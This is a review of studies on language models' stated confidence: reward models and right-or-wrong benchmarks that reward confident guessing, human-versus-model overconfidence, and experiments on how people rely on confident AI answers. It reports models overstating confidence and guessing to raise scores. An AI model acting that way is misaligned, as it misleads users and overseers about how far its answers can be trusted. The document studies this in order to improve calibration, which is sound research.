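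The raters marked down hedging but didn't favour people who said they were certain. They therefore preferred plain statements to hedged ones, and readers tend to take plain statements as confident. But the difference in the human data is small, and the hedges themselves may not have caused it, because a writer who doesn't know the answer is likely to hedge and also to write a worse answer.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of each answer that differed only in stated confidence. One copy had a random confidence score from 7 to 10, and the other had one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, even for answers that raters had rejected. Language models trained with RLHF or DPO also stated high confidence more often than earlier versions of the same models.

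Leng and colleagues then tried to reverse the incentive. In one method, they retrained the reward model to score high confidence above low confidence on answers that raters had chosen, and the reverse on rejected ones. On a set of school maths problems, this reduced one model's expected calibration error by 6.44 percentage points compared with ordinary RLHF, and accuracy rose by 2.73 points. Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

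$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here *r̂* is the score for the answer without its confidence statement, Δ is a running average of past scores, and *s* is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. If the average is 0.4 and an answer scores 1, stating 90% raises the reward to 1.48 and stating 10% lowers it to 0.52. If the answer scores 0, stating 90% gives a reward of −0.32 and stating 10% gives 0.32.

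This method also improved calibration, but the adjustment is a straight line in *s*, so a model always gets the highest reward by stating 0% or 100%, depending on whether similar answers score above or below average. A squared penalty would instead reward a model for stating exactly how likely it is to be right. For example, if the reward is 1 − (*s* − *y*)², where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that is right 70% of the time will average 0.79 if it states 70% and only 0.70 if it states 100%. However, the squared penalty requires someone to establish which answers are right, whereas Leng and colleagues used only preferences.

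### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even graders who know the right answers can encourage unwarranted confidence. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. For the other 40, one responds "I don't know", while the other guesses and gets 10 right. The model that guesses scores 70 and the other scores 60, even though guessing also produced 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing errors. Giving a model access to a search engine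 doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises its score on average when the search finds nothing useful.

Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold *t*, tell the model what it is, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points. (The paper's text prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) With that penalty, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the guesser falls to 70 − 90 = −20.

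Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives, and they didn't train models under both grading rules to measure how much the grading matters. Their argument is also better at explaining why a model answers at all than why the answer sounds sure, since a grader who checks only the date would give "possibly September 30" the same mark as "September 30". The ratings that Zhou and Leng studied help explain why models leave out the "possibly".

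### Comparing models with people

People are often overconfident too, so overconfident models aren't necessarily worse than human advisers. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks in five studies. In three of them, after a short practice round with feedback, both groups predicted their score, did the task without feedback, and then estimated their score. The table shows the averages for guessing what 20 sketches depicted and for answering 22 trivia questions with two options each.

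| Task | Participant | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| Trivia | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Trivia | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
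| Trivia | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

Gemini identified about one of 20 sketches and then estimated that it had identified 14. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use experiences such as struggling to remember something, which models presumably lack. Bittel writes in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. That fits the sketch results but not the trivia results. Both Claude models' estimates became more accurate after the trivia task, while people's estimates fell below the 11 correct answers they could expect from tossing a coin.

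The other studies were just as mixed. ChatGPT's estimate of its accuracy in predicting American football games was 67.1%, and its actual accuracy was 66.4%. For predictions of Oscar winners, Gemini's average estimate matched its average score. But on 30 questions about an unnamed university, which nobody could look up, ChatGPT's estimate was 22.7 right answers and its score was 16.3. No single figure describes how overconfident AI is, and all of these models are now old.

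Averages also don't show whether a model's confidence varies with the question. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models' confidence changed less with difficulty than people's does. The models' confidence did change when the researchers told them to answer as an expert, a layman, or someone of a particular race, gender or age, although their accuracy stayed the same. A user who begins with "you are a leading cardiologist" may therefore get a more confident answer that is no more likely to be right.

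A model's stated confidence is of little use if it hardly varies, even when it is usually justified. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o gave 232 of its 237 exam answers a confidence score of 8 or more. It was right on 71% of those answers and 70% of all 237, so a high score was almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

### Measurements from 2026

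How a researcher asks for confidence can matter as much as which model they test. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on short logic stories. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one. The model should express uncertainty when asked whether the pencil is in the blue box.

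The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of such cases when it completed a sentence and could write "might" instead of "is". The figure was 27% when it could answer "I don't know" and 80% when it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5. The 80% may be partly due to the question, since a 5 could also mean that the model is certain the clues don't settle the matter. The two meanings are hard to separate because the prompt asked for a rating without first asking for an answer.

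Mazzaccara and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network and identified 20 features, which are patterns of internal activity, that pushed the model towards words like "might". Strengthening these features corrected 32 of 34 wrongly certain sentences, and suppressing them removed the uncertainty from sentences that had correctly expressed it. Certainty had no comparable set of features. The model seems to express certainty unless the uncertainty features are active enough to override it. Strengthening the same features corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings, so a model can misstate its confidence in words and in numbers for different reasons. Larger models, or models that reason at length before answering, may work differently.

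Newer commercial models can do much better, at least on short factual questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave 99 trivia questions to Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash and had them state their confidence in each answer. Both models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
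|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek Flash | 90.9% | 0.029 | 0.956 |

An AUC of 0.94 means that a right answer almost always came with more confidence than a wrong one. In Cash's trivia study, the best AUC was 0.65. The difference doesn't show how much models have improved, because Cash and colleagues deliberately wrote questions whose answers were hard to find. Meyer and colleagues had only eight or nine wrong answers from each model, too few for a precise estimate.

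Marking errors also affected their results. Automatic marking had counted several right answers as wrong, for example because the model gave a surname without a first name. Correcting these mistakes raised accuracy by three or four points and made both models look better calibrated. Faulty answer keys may also explain some of the overconfidence found in other studies.

Stated confidence still depended on the wording of the question. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and varied how they asked about its accuracy, for example by asking for the probability that it was wrong. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed an 80% threshold. Someone who double-checks every answer below 80% would therefore check different answers depending on how they phrased the question.

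Asking a model the same question again was a poorer guide to whether its answer was right than asking it to state its confidence as a number. When asked three more times, DeepSeek repeated its wrong answer every time for four of its nine errors, and Claude did so for two of its eight. This resembles Koriat's finding that a person's second opinion tends to repeat the errors of the first.

### Training as a hidden track record

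A model's confidence, like a human adviser's, can rest on a track record. Pretraining scores the model's predictions at every step, and the calibration this produces holds on exam questions that the model was not specifically trained to answer. In that sense, a calibrated 80% summarises how often similar predictions came true. Training could in principle correct a model's stated confidence before anyone hears it, much as a listener uses Boris's record to correct his.

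To encourage a model to state its confidence accurately, graders have to score the stated confidence as well as the answer. A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't reward a model for stating 60% instead of 95%. The graders also have to know the truth, because raters who can't check an answer will reward whatever seems right to them. Some developers have tried to meet these conditions. Meyer and colleagues cite one such attempt, LoVeC, which uses reinforcement learning to train models to attach a confidence score to each statement in a long answer.

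A model that is perfectly calibrated on a test may still be overconfident on a particular user's questions. Suppose it states 90% confidence on each of 1,000 test questions and gets 900 right. Of these questions, 800 were general, and it got 780 right. The other 200 were about nursing, and it got 120 right. A nurse who asks only nursing questions can then expect about 60% of the model's answers to be right. A user's questions may also differ from all of the test questions. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may get a question wrong because little in their training data resembles it, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier.

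The record is most likely to carry over when someone asks the same version of the model a short factual question, similar in kind and wording to those that developers have often graded. It is least likely to carry over to specialised work, recent events or long answers that nobody has marked claim by claim. Users can't tell from a stated confidence of "90%" which case applies.

A hospital could measure how far a model's stated confidence differs from its accuracy by grading the model's answers to a sample of the hospital's own questions. Its nurses could then correct the stated figure. But the correction wouldn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones if the model stated the same confidence every time, as GPT-4o nearly did on the nursing exam.

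## Experiments on how people judge a confident AI answer without feedback

Few chatbot answers come with a numerical confidence score, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues tested how well people can do this in two experiments with 301 participants. In the first, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. All three models are now several generations old.

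### What readers can tell from an explanation

| Model | Answers right | AUC of internal confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers were only slightly better than chance (0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones, and much worse than the models' own probabilities. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not significantly better at judging answers on it.

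The readers' estimates were also less well calibrated than the internal probabilities, and on the exam questions this was mainly because people trusted the models too much. The choice of questions may explain part of this excess trust. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that covered the range of internal confidence fairly evenly, so they included more doubtful answers than a random sample would have. A reader who expected the models to do as well as usual would have trusted them too much here, even if they understood every explanation. But too much trust overall can't explain the low AUC, which measures only how well the estimates separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

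Readers may have done badly because they missed signs of doubt in the explanations, or because the explanations contained few such signs. To find out which, researchers need to vary how confident the same answer sounds.

### Changing only the wording

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models word each explanation as sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. Each version also came in three lengths, and the shortest stated only the answer and the level of confidence. Different readers saw different versions of the same answer, so the answer was equally likely to be right whichever version they read.

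For all three models, readers trusted the "sure" versions most and the "not sure" versions least. This is good evidence that stated confidence by itself affects trust. The evidence is clearest for the shortest versions, because the longer "not sure" explanations often also included reasons for doubt.

Readers also trusted long explanations (typically 115 words for GPT-3.5) more than short ones (34 words), and short ones more than a bare statement of confidence. But the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements. Both figures are low partly because the wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, so phrases like "I am sure" didn't help readers judge the answers.

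Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. When that confidence was low, they kept only the estimates of people who had happened to read the "not sure" version, and they did the same with the matching versions for medium and high confidence. In the remaining trials, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that leave out a model's uncertainty were therefore at least part of the problem. However, nobody in the experiment used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence, and people who got used to one might rely on it more or check it less.

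Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence improved people's estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers to the exam questions. Steyvers and colleagues attributed this to a lack of independent knowledge. After reading the model's answer, people chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

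As long as the model's probabilities are right, a reader who knows nothing about the subject should keep even a very doubtful answer. The model chooses the most probable of four options, so its choice has a probability of at least 25%. If that probability is 40%, the other three options average 20%. Recognising the doubt would help someone who could look the answer up, ask a colleague or leave the question blank, but the people in this experiment had to choose an option.

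Internal confidence is also an imperfect guide to whether an answer is right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews the literature on factual questions and finds that the AUC of models' confidence is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, so the figures for these three older models are typical. In one of its examples, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

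### Showing the model's stated confidence

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), Sun, Li and colleagues tested what happens when people see a model's confidence as a number. They generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training. People working alone got 66% right and were 70% confident on average. GPT-4o was about as accurate as people and OpenAI's o1 was slightly more accurate, but all five models tested were too confident by at least 20 percentage points.

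In a second experiment, participants answered each question, stated their confidence and then had a chance to revise both. Before revising, one group saw a model's answer, another saw the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither. Seeing a model's answer raised accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, and adding the model's confidence did not significantly change this gain. But participants' own confidence rose more than their accuracy, as the table shows in percentage points.

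| Change after seeing the model's response | Answer only | Answer and stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence, all answers | +4.2 | +7.6 |
| Accuracy, when people had been less sure | +8.6 | +11.9 |
| Overconfidence, when people had been less sure | +7.0 | +14.1 |

Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of showing the confidence figure, because both saw answers from the same models. It doesn't show how people respond to different figures, since nobody varied the figure for a given answer. The figures were nearly always high, and Sun and colleagues counted 80% to 90% as low confidence for a model.

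Even those figures were useful to anyone who knew how they related to accuracy. At 100% confidence, GPT-4o and o1 were right roughly 80% to 86% of the time. Accuracy fell by about 25 points when confidence fell by 10, so answers given at 90% confidence were right only about 55% to 61% of the time, which is not much better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

People had no track record showing how reliable the model's stated confidence was. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that the answer is yes, and a model's answer is no, with 90% stated confidence. If she takes that figure at face value and assumes that her errors and the model's are independent, the odds of no are 9 × (0.4/0.6) = 6, and she should become 86% sure of no. If she knows that the model's answers at 90% stated confidence are right 58% of the time, the odds of no are about 0.92, and she should still slightly favor yes. In the experiment,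 model answers with 80% to 90% stated confidence made people more overconfident without making them more accurate.

People who had been fairly sure of their own answer hardly reacted to the model. This fits earlier research on human advisers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites studies in which people asked for advice less often when they were confident in their own ability, and more often when the adviser seemed expert or confident. According to the paper, it is unclear how far these findings apply to generative AI.

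Whether the extra overconfidence does harm depends on what people do with the answer. Someone who only has to say yes or no is better off with the AI's help. Sun and colleagues show in a theoretical model that someone who also has to decide how much to invest can end up worse off. Suppose an investment of *x* costs *x*²/2 and returns *x* if the answer is right. The best investment then equals the true probability of being right, but people invest according to their confidence. A person who is right 66% of the time and 70% confident earns 0.217 on average. If the AI's help raises accuracy to 73% and confidence to 85%, the average rises to 0.259. If confidence rises to 78% while accuracy stays at 66%, the average falls to 0.211. This loss is small, but it would be larger for someone whose spending depended more on how sure they felt.

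### Quiz players who ignored the number

Expert quiz players paid little attention to AI systems' confidence scores in a competition. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from 16 systems. On questions that teams answered together, the players first agreed on an answer. They then saw an answer, an explanation and a confidence score from each of two AI systems, and gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%.

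The AI systems' confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched answers. One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, watched recordings of the matches and noted the reasons teams gave. Teams cited agreement between the AI systems in 54.8% of decisions, their own knowledge in 35.0% and confidence scores in only 2.2%, though the scores may also have influenced teams that didn't mention them. In one case, one AI system agreed with the players with 95% confidence, while the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players correctly switched to the second answer because its explanation cited the text of the question.

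Ignoring the AI systems' confidence scores was probably sensible. Decisions based on them were right 52.3% of the time, and when the humans and the AI systems disagreed, choosing by the systems' confidence did little better than chance. Different developers had built the systems, so a score of 93% from one and 87% from another were not on the same scale.

Agreement between the two systems influenced teams more. Teams switched to the right answer 82% of the time when both systems gave it, and 45% of the time when the systems disagreed and one was right. AI answers led teams to give up a right answer 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer. Many of the systems ran on the same few language models, so two that agreed may have been less independent than they looked.

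The tournament is weaker evidence about stated confidence than the experiments that changed wording or added numbers, because Gor and colleagues didn't assign confidence scores at random. Answers with higher scores may also have had better explanations or come from easier questions. The players also saw results as they played, unlike participants who judge an AI system without feedback. When one system gave "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence and the correct answer was Christ, its team immediately asked to mute it. When the two systems disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right AI answer rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

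### AI answers in place of "I don't know"

When the quiz players had no answer of their own or weren't sure of it, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, which served them well because the AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. The preprint *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines what happens when the AI is almost always wrong, and reports five experiments with 3,132 people.

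Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film called *Momo*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make something up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all the questions wrong. Participants could always say they didn't know or leave the answer blank. The table shows how often they did so and how often they answered correctly, as percentages of all questions.

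| Study | Money at stake | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

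People could choose whether to ask the AI in the first four studies, while in the last study its answer appeared automatically. The results were similar. Across the conditions with no money at stake, accuracy averaged 27.5% without the AI and 9.2% with it.

The drop in accuracy means that some people gave up a correct answer that they knew or could have worked out. If the AI had only led people to give wrong answers instead of saying "I don't know", the share of correct answers would have stayed the same.

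People who had the AI also felt much surer of their answers. In the second study, when no money was at stake, their confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for people without it. The 29.6 average may include low ratings from people who had just said they didn't know the answer. But even if all of those ratings had been zero, average confidence in the remaining answers would have been only about 36.

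Financial stakes helped a little. Participants gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. With these stakes, they asked the AI less often and got more questions right when it was available. At these rates, people in the third study would still have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions with the AI, compared with 3 cents without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that the AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on how often people said "I don't know", but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies that tested it.

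Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the AI was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. With these payments, it makes sense to give an answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, and someone used to an AI assistant that is right most of the time could reasonably have expected the same of this one. The newer models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, were often right on all but the hardest question. Participants certainly over-relied on the AI in the sense that they accepted wrong answers, but it is harder to say whether they trusted it more than they had reason to. The researchers note that nobody has tested whether people give up answering "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right.

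We also can't tell from the experiments how much the AI's confidence mattered. Every participant who asked for advice got an answer in the model's usual style, and no group saw the same answers written hesitantly. So the results show that people defer to AI answers, but they might have deferred even if the AI had sounded unsure. No group got the same wrong answers from a person, either.

### The same choices from a person and a machine

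Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, compared how people judge the confidence of humans and machines in seven experiments. In most of them, participants were told they were watching either another person or a machine decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers generated the choices and response times in the same way for both. After each choice, participants rated how confident the person or machine seemed, from 0 to 100, although neither ever stated any confidence.

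| What participants watched | Confidence attributed to the machine | Confidence attributed to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, at human speed ("robot") | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Finding the pattern, at machine speed ("robot") | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding the pattern, at machine speed ("computer algorithm") | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Choosing the country with the larger or smaller population | 63.2 | 59.1 |
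| Naming the emotion on a face | 69.9 | 70.3 |

Participants thought the machine was more confident on every task except judging emotions, where there was no significant difference overall. The gap shrank but didn't disappear as they watched more choices. They also took quick answers as a sign of confidence, which is reasonable with people but could mislead them about a machine that answers hard questions as quickly as easy ones.

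A further experiment suggests that the extra confidence arises because people infer confidence from accuracy, the reverse of the confidence heuristic. Participants first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and saw after each choice whether it was correct. Both algorithms then made choices with 65% accuracy, and participants received no feedback. They rated the algorithm that had done better earlier as more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1.

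That isn't necessarily a mistake, since it is reasonable to expect an image-recognition program to be good at recognising images. Another experiment tested whether people also follow the machine more, which matters more for decisions. In it, 52 people searched for the pattern themselves, saw the choice of another person or an algorithm, and could then change their minds. The two advisers were equally accurate. When the advice contradicted their first choice, participants switched about 30% of the time, and more often when the advice came from the algorithm. They received occasional feedback on the accuracy of their final choices, but not on each piece of advice.

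Participants in that experiment had to guess how accurate each adviser was. In research described in PsyPost's *Believing you're working with a machine lowers your confidence*, people learned that a human and a machine partner performed equally well. Their own first answers were just as accurate with either partner, but they still changed their answers more often and felt less confident in their decisions when they believed their partner was a machine.

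So people may follow an AI system more than an equally accurate person, at least on visual tasks. The advice experiment can't show whether this is because they think the system is surer or because they expect it to be right more often. A better test would have an AI and a human adviser give the same answers with the same stated confidence, some at 60% and some at 90%. If people gave the AI's answers more weight at both levels, the AI label would have an effect apart from stated confidence. If raising stated confidence from 60% to 90% increased the AI's influence more than the human's, people would be giving the AI's stated confidence more weight than a person's.

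None of the main experiments described here included that test. Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the answers sounded, and Sun and colleagues varied whether people saw the model's confidence, but neither study included a human adviser. Colombatto and Fleming included a human adviser who was as accurate as the machine, but neither adviser gave a confidence level.

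## Experiments on whether feedback teaches people to discount AI confidence

Most people in the experiments so far never learned whether the AI had been right, so they couldn't tell how reliable its stated confidence was. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested what happens when people learn after every answer whether the AI was right.

Two hundred people each judged 50 answers from a simulated AI. On each trial, a participant watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. The participant said whether the AI was right, was immediately told the answer, and earned a cent if the judgment was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder didn't help. People could only succeed by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

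Each person judged one of four AIs, all of which were right half the time. In the table, "early" means the first ten trials and "late" means the last ten.

| AI | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | People's accuracy, early | People's accuracy, late | Wrong answers accepted, early | Wrong answers accepted, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% | 48% | 18% |
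| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% | 62% | 19% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% | – | – |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% | 68% | 35% |

Participants learned to discount the overconfident AI. Someone who accepted every answer above 50% confidence, and guessed at exactly 50%, would have judged about 75% of its answers correctly. Participants judged 87% correctly, so they must have raised their cut-off for accepting an answer.

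People had more trouble with the reversed AI. Its confidence was as informative as the standard AI's, but they had to accept its hesitant answers and reject its confident ones. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people in this group were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

### How beliefs about the AI changed

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person's belief about the AI is a straight line in log-odds. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then

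$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and the slope *w* is how much attention they pay to its confidence. Someone who takes the stated confidence at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1. Someone who ignores it has *w* = 0, and someone who has understood that the AI's confidence is reversed has a negative *w*.

On average, people started with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. A stated 75% has log-odds of 1.10, so their belief had log-odds of 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.10 = 1.36, or a probability of about 80%. When the overconfident AI stated confidence near 75%, it was right only about half the time. By the last trial, *b* had fallen to −1.9 for people with this AI, and *w* had risen to about 2.8. The next table shows the beliefs calculated from these averages. Its last column is calculated from the formula that generated the AI's confidence.

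| Overconfident AI's stated confidence | Believed chance it is right, at first | Believed chance it is right, at the end | How often it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | 13% | under 1% |
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

About nine in ten of the AI's wrong answers had a stated confidence of 60% or less, and people's beliefs changed most in that range. They still trusted the AI too much when its stated confidence was 70%.

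The model updates both numbers after every trial. With *g* = 1 if the AI was right and *g* = 0 if it was wrong,

$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g-v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g-v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates *α* set how much one prediction error changes a belief, and they can differ for right and wrong answers. Suppose the overconfident AI gives a wrong answer at 60% confidence on the first trial. The person believed the answer was 71% likely to be right, so the prediction error is −0.71. This group's average learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for *b* and 0.05 for *w*, so *b* falls from 0.60 to 0.27 and *w* hardly changes. The next time the AI states 60% confidence, the person believes it is 63% likely to be right.

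Wrong answers mainly lowered general trust, which makes sense because this AI's mistakes clustered around 50% confidence. The log-odds are zero there, so the slope has no effect and only a lower intercept (less general trust) could correct them.

People who failed to learn with the reversed AI ended with an average slope of 0.01, meaning they had stopped following its confidence but hadn't started using it in reverse. Those who learned reached −2.15. Both groups adjusted their general trust at similar rates, but the learners changed their slope about 30 times as fast after a wrong answer.

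Participants never reported these beliefs. The model estimates them by assuming that someone who thinks the AI is 70% likely to be right will accept its answer 70% of the time. A person who always accepts answers they think are more than 50% likely to be right would seem much surer than they are, so some of the rise in the slope may reflect more decisive answers rather than stronger beliefs.

### Why chatbot users have a harder task

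The experiment shows that people can learn to correct an AI's stated confidence, but under conditions that chatbot users rarely have. Participants learned the correct answer within seconds on every trial. A chatbot user usually has to look it up, and may be least inclined to do so when the chatbot sounds sure, just as Sah's judges were least inclined to check confident human advisers. Half of the simulated AI's answers were wrong, so participants saw about 25 mistakes in 50 trials. They would have to check about 500 answers from a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time to see as many.

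The AI's confidence also separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99, and a perfect learner could have judged 97% of its answers correctly. Steyvers and colleagues found an AUC of 0.75 for the internal confidence of two older models. At that level, a perfect learner on the same kind of task would judge only about 68% of answers correctly. Feedback would also be much noisier, because confident answers would often be wrong and hesitant ones often right.

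The standard AI also didn't represent a well-calibrated chatbot. Its confidence was on the correct side of 50%, but more than 99% of the answers it gave at 70% confidence were right. The experiment tested whether people could find the right confidence cut-off, which is easier than learning that 70% confidence means a 70% chance of being right.

Feedback also can't teach people to use a signal that isn't in a chatbot's answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed people recorded messages from an AI that was choosing puzzle pieces on someone's instructions. People who saw only its usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong choices and did no better than chance at telling right choices from wrong ones (AUC 0.50).

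Participants in the dot experiment had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the AI's answer. Chatbot users often have some, which can help them spot mistakes, but they then have to judge how reliable their own knowledge is as well as the AI's answer. They also ask about many subjects, and the AI's accuracy at a given level of confidence can vary from one subject to another. The experiment used only one task, with a fixed relation between confidence and accuracy.

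### Ten examples and a warning

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Each person guessed, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their guess. Participants got feedback only early in the experiment. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the participant's group. People working alone were right 65% of the time.

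In the first experiment, 126 people answered ten practice questions without feedback and then 30 more. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. Seeing the AI's answers raised this whole group's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for people with the calibrated AI. People with the underconfident AI gained 6.5 points, because they rejected too many of its correct answers.

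In the second experiment, another 126 people first read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also received feedback on each practice question and learned the AI's overall score. Of those with the overconfident AI, 74% recognised that it was overconfident. Their rate of over-reliance was 32%, compared with 41% in the first experiment. But they rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, which was not significantly better than the 7.2 points in the first experiment.

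The warning may have led people to correct too much. It described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the actual gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from a stated confidence of 80% would get 60%, below their own accuracy of 65%, and would ignore the AI. Subtracting 10 would give 70%, high enough to make the AI's answer worth following.

Ten practice questions were too few to show whether the AI was overconfident. It got three wrong, but an AI that was right 80% of the time would get at least three out of ten wrong about a third of the time. People also lost some trust in the AI's answers, even though its accuracy was the same in every group. Li and colleagues suggest that people may see overconfidence in an AI as arrogance, as they do in human colleagues. If so, people need to learn both that the AI's stated confidence is wrong and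 how far to adjust it.

### Users who become as confident as the AI

Working with an AI can also change people's confidence in themselves, even when the AI is well calibrated. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted whether individuals in a census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. They made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, while people were right about 64% of the time.

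During the middle block, people stated their confidence in their own prediction before they saw the AI's answer to that question. Their average confidence still moved closer to the AI's, and it stayed closer after the AI was gone. This resembles the confidence matching between human partners, except that the AI didn't adjust to them. The shift was similar whether the AI advised people, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

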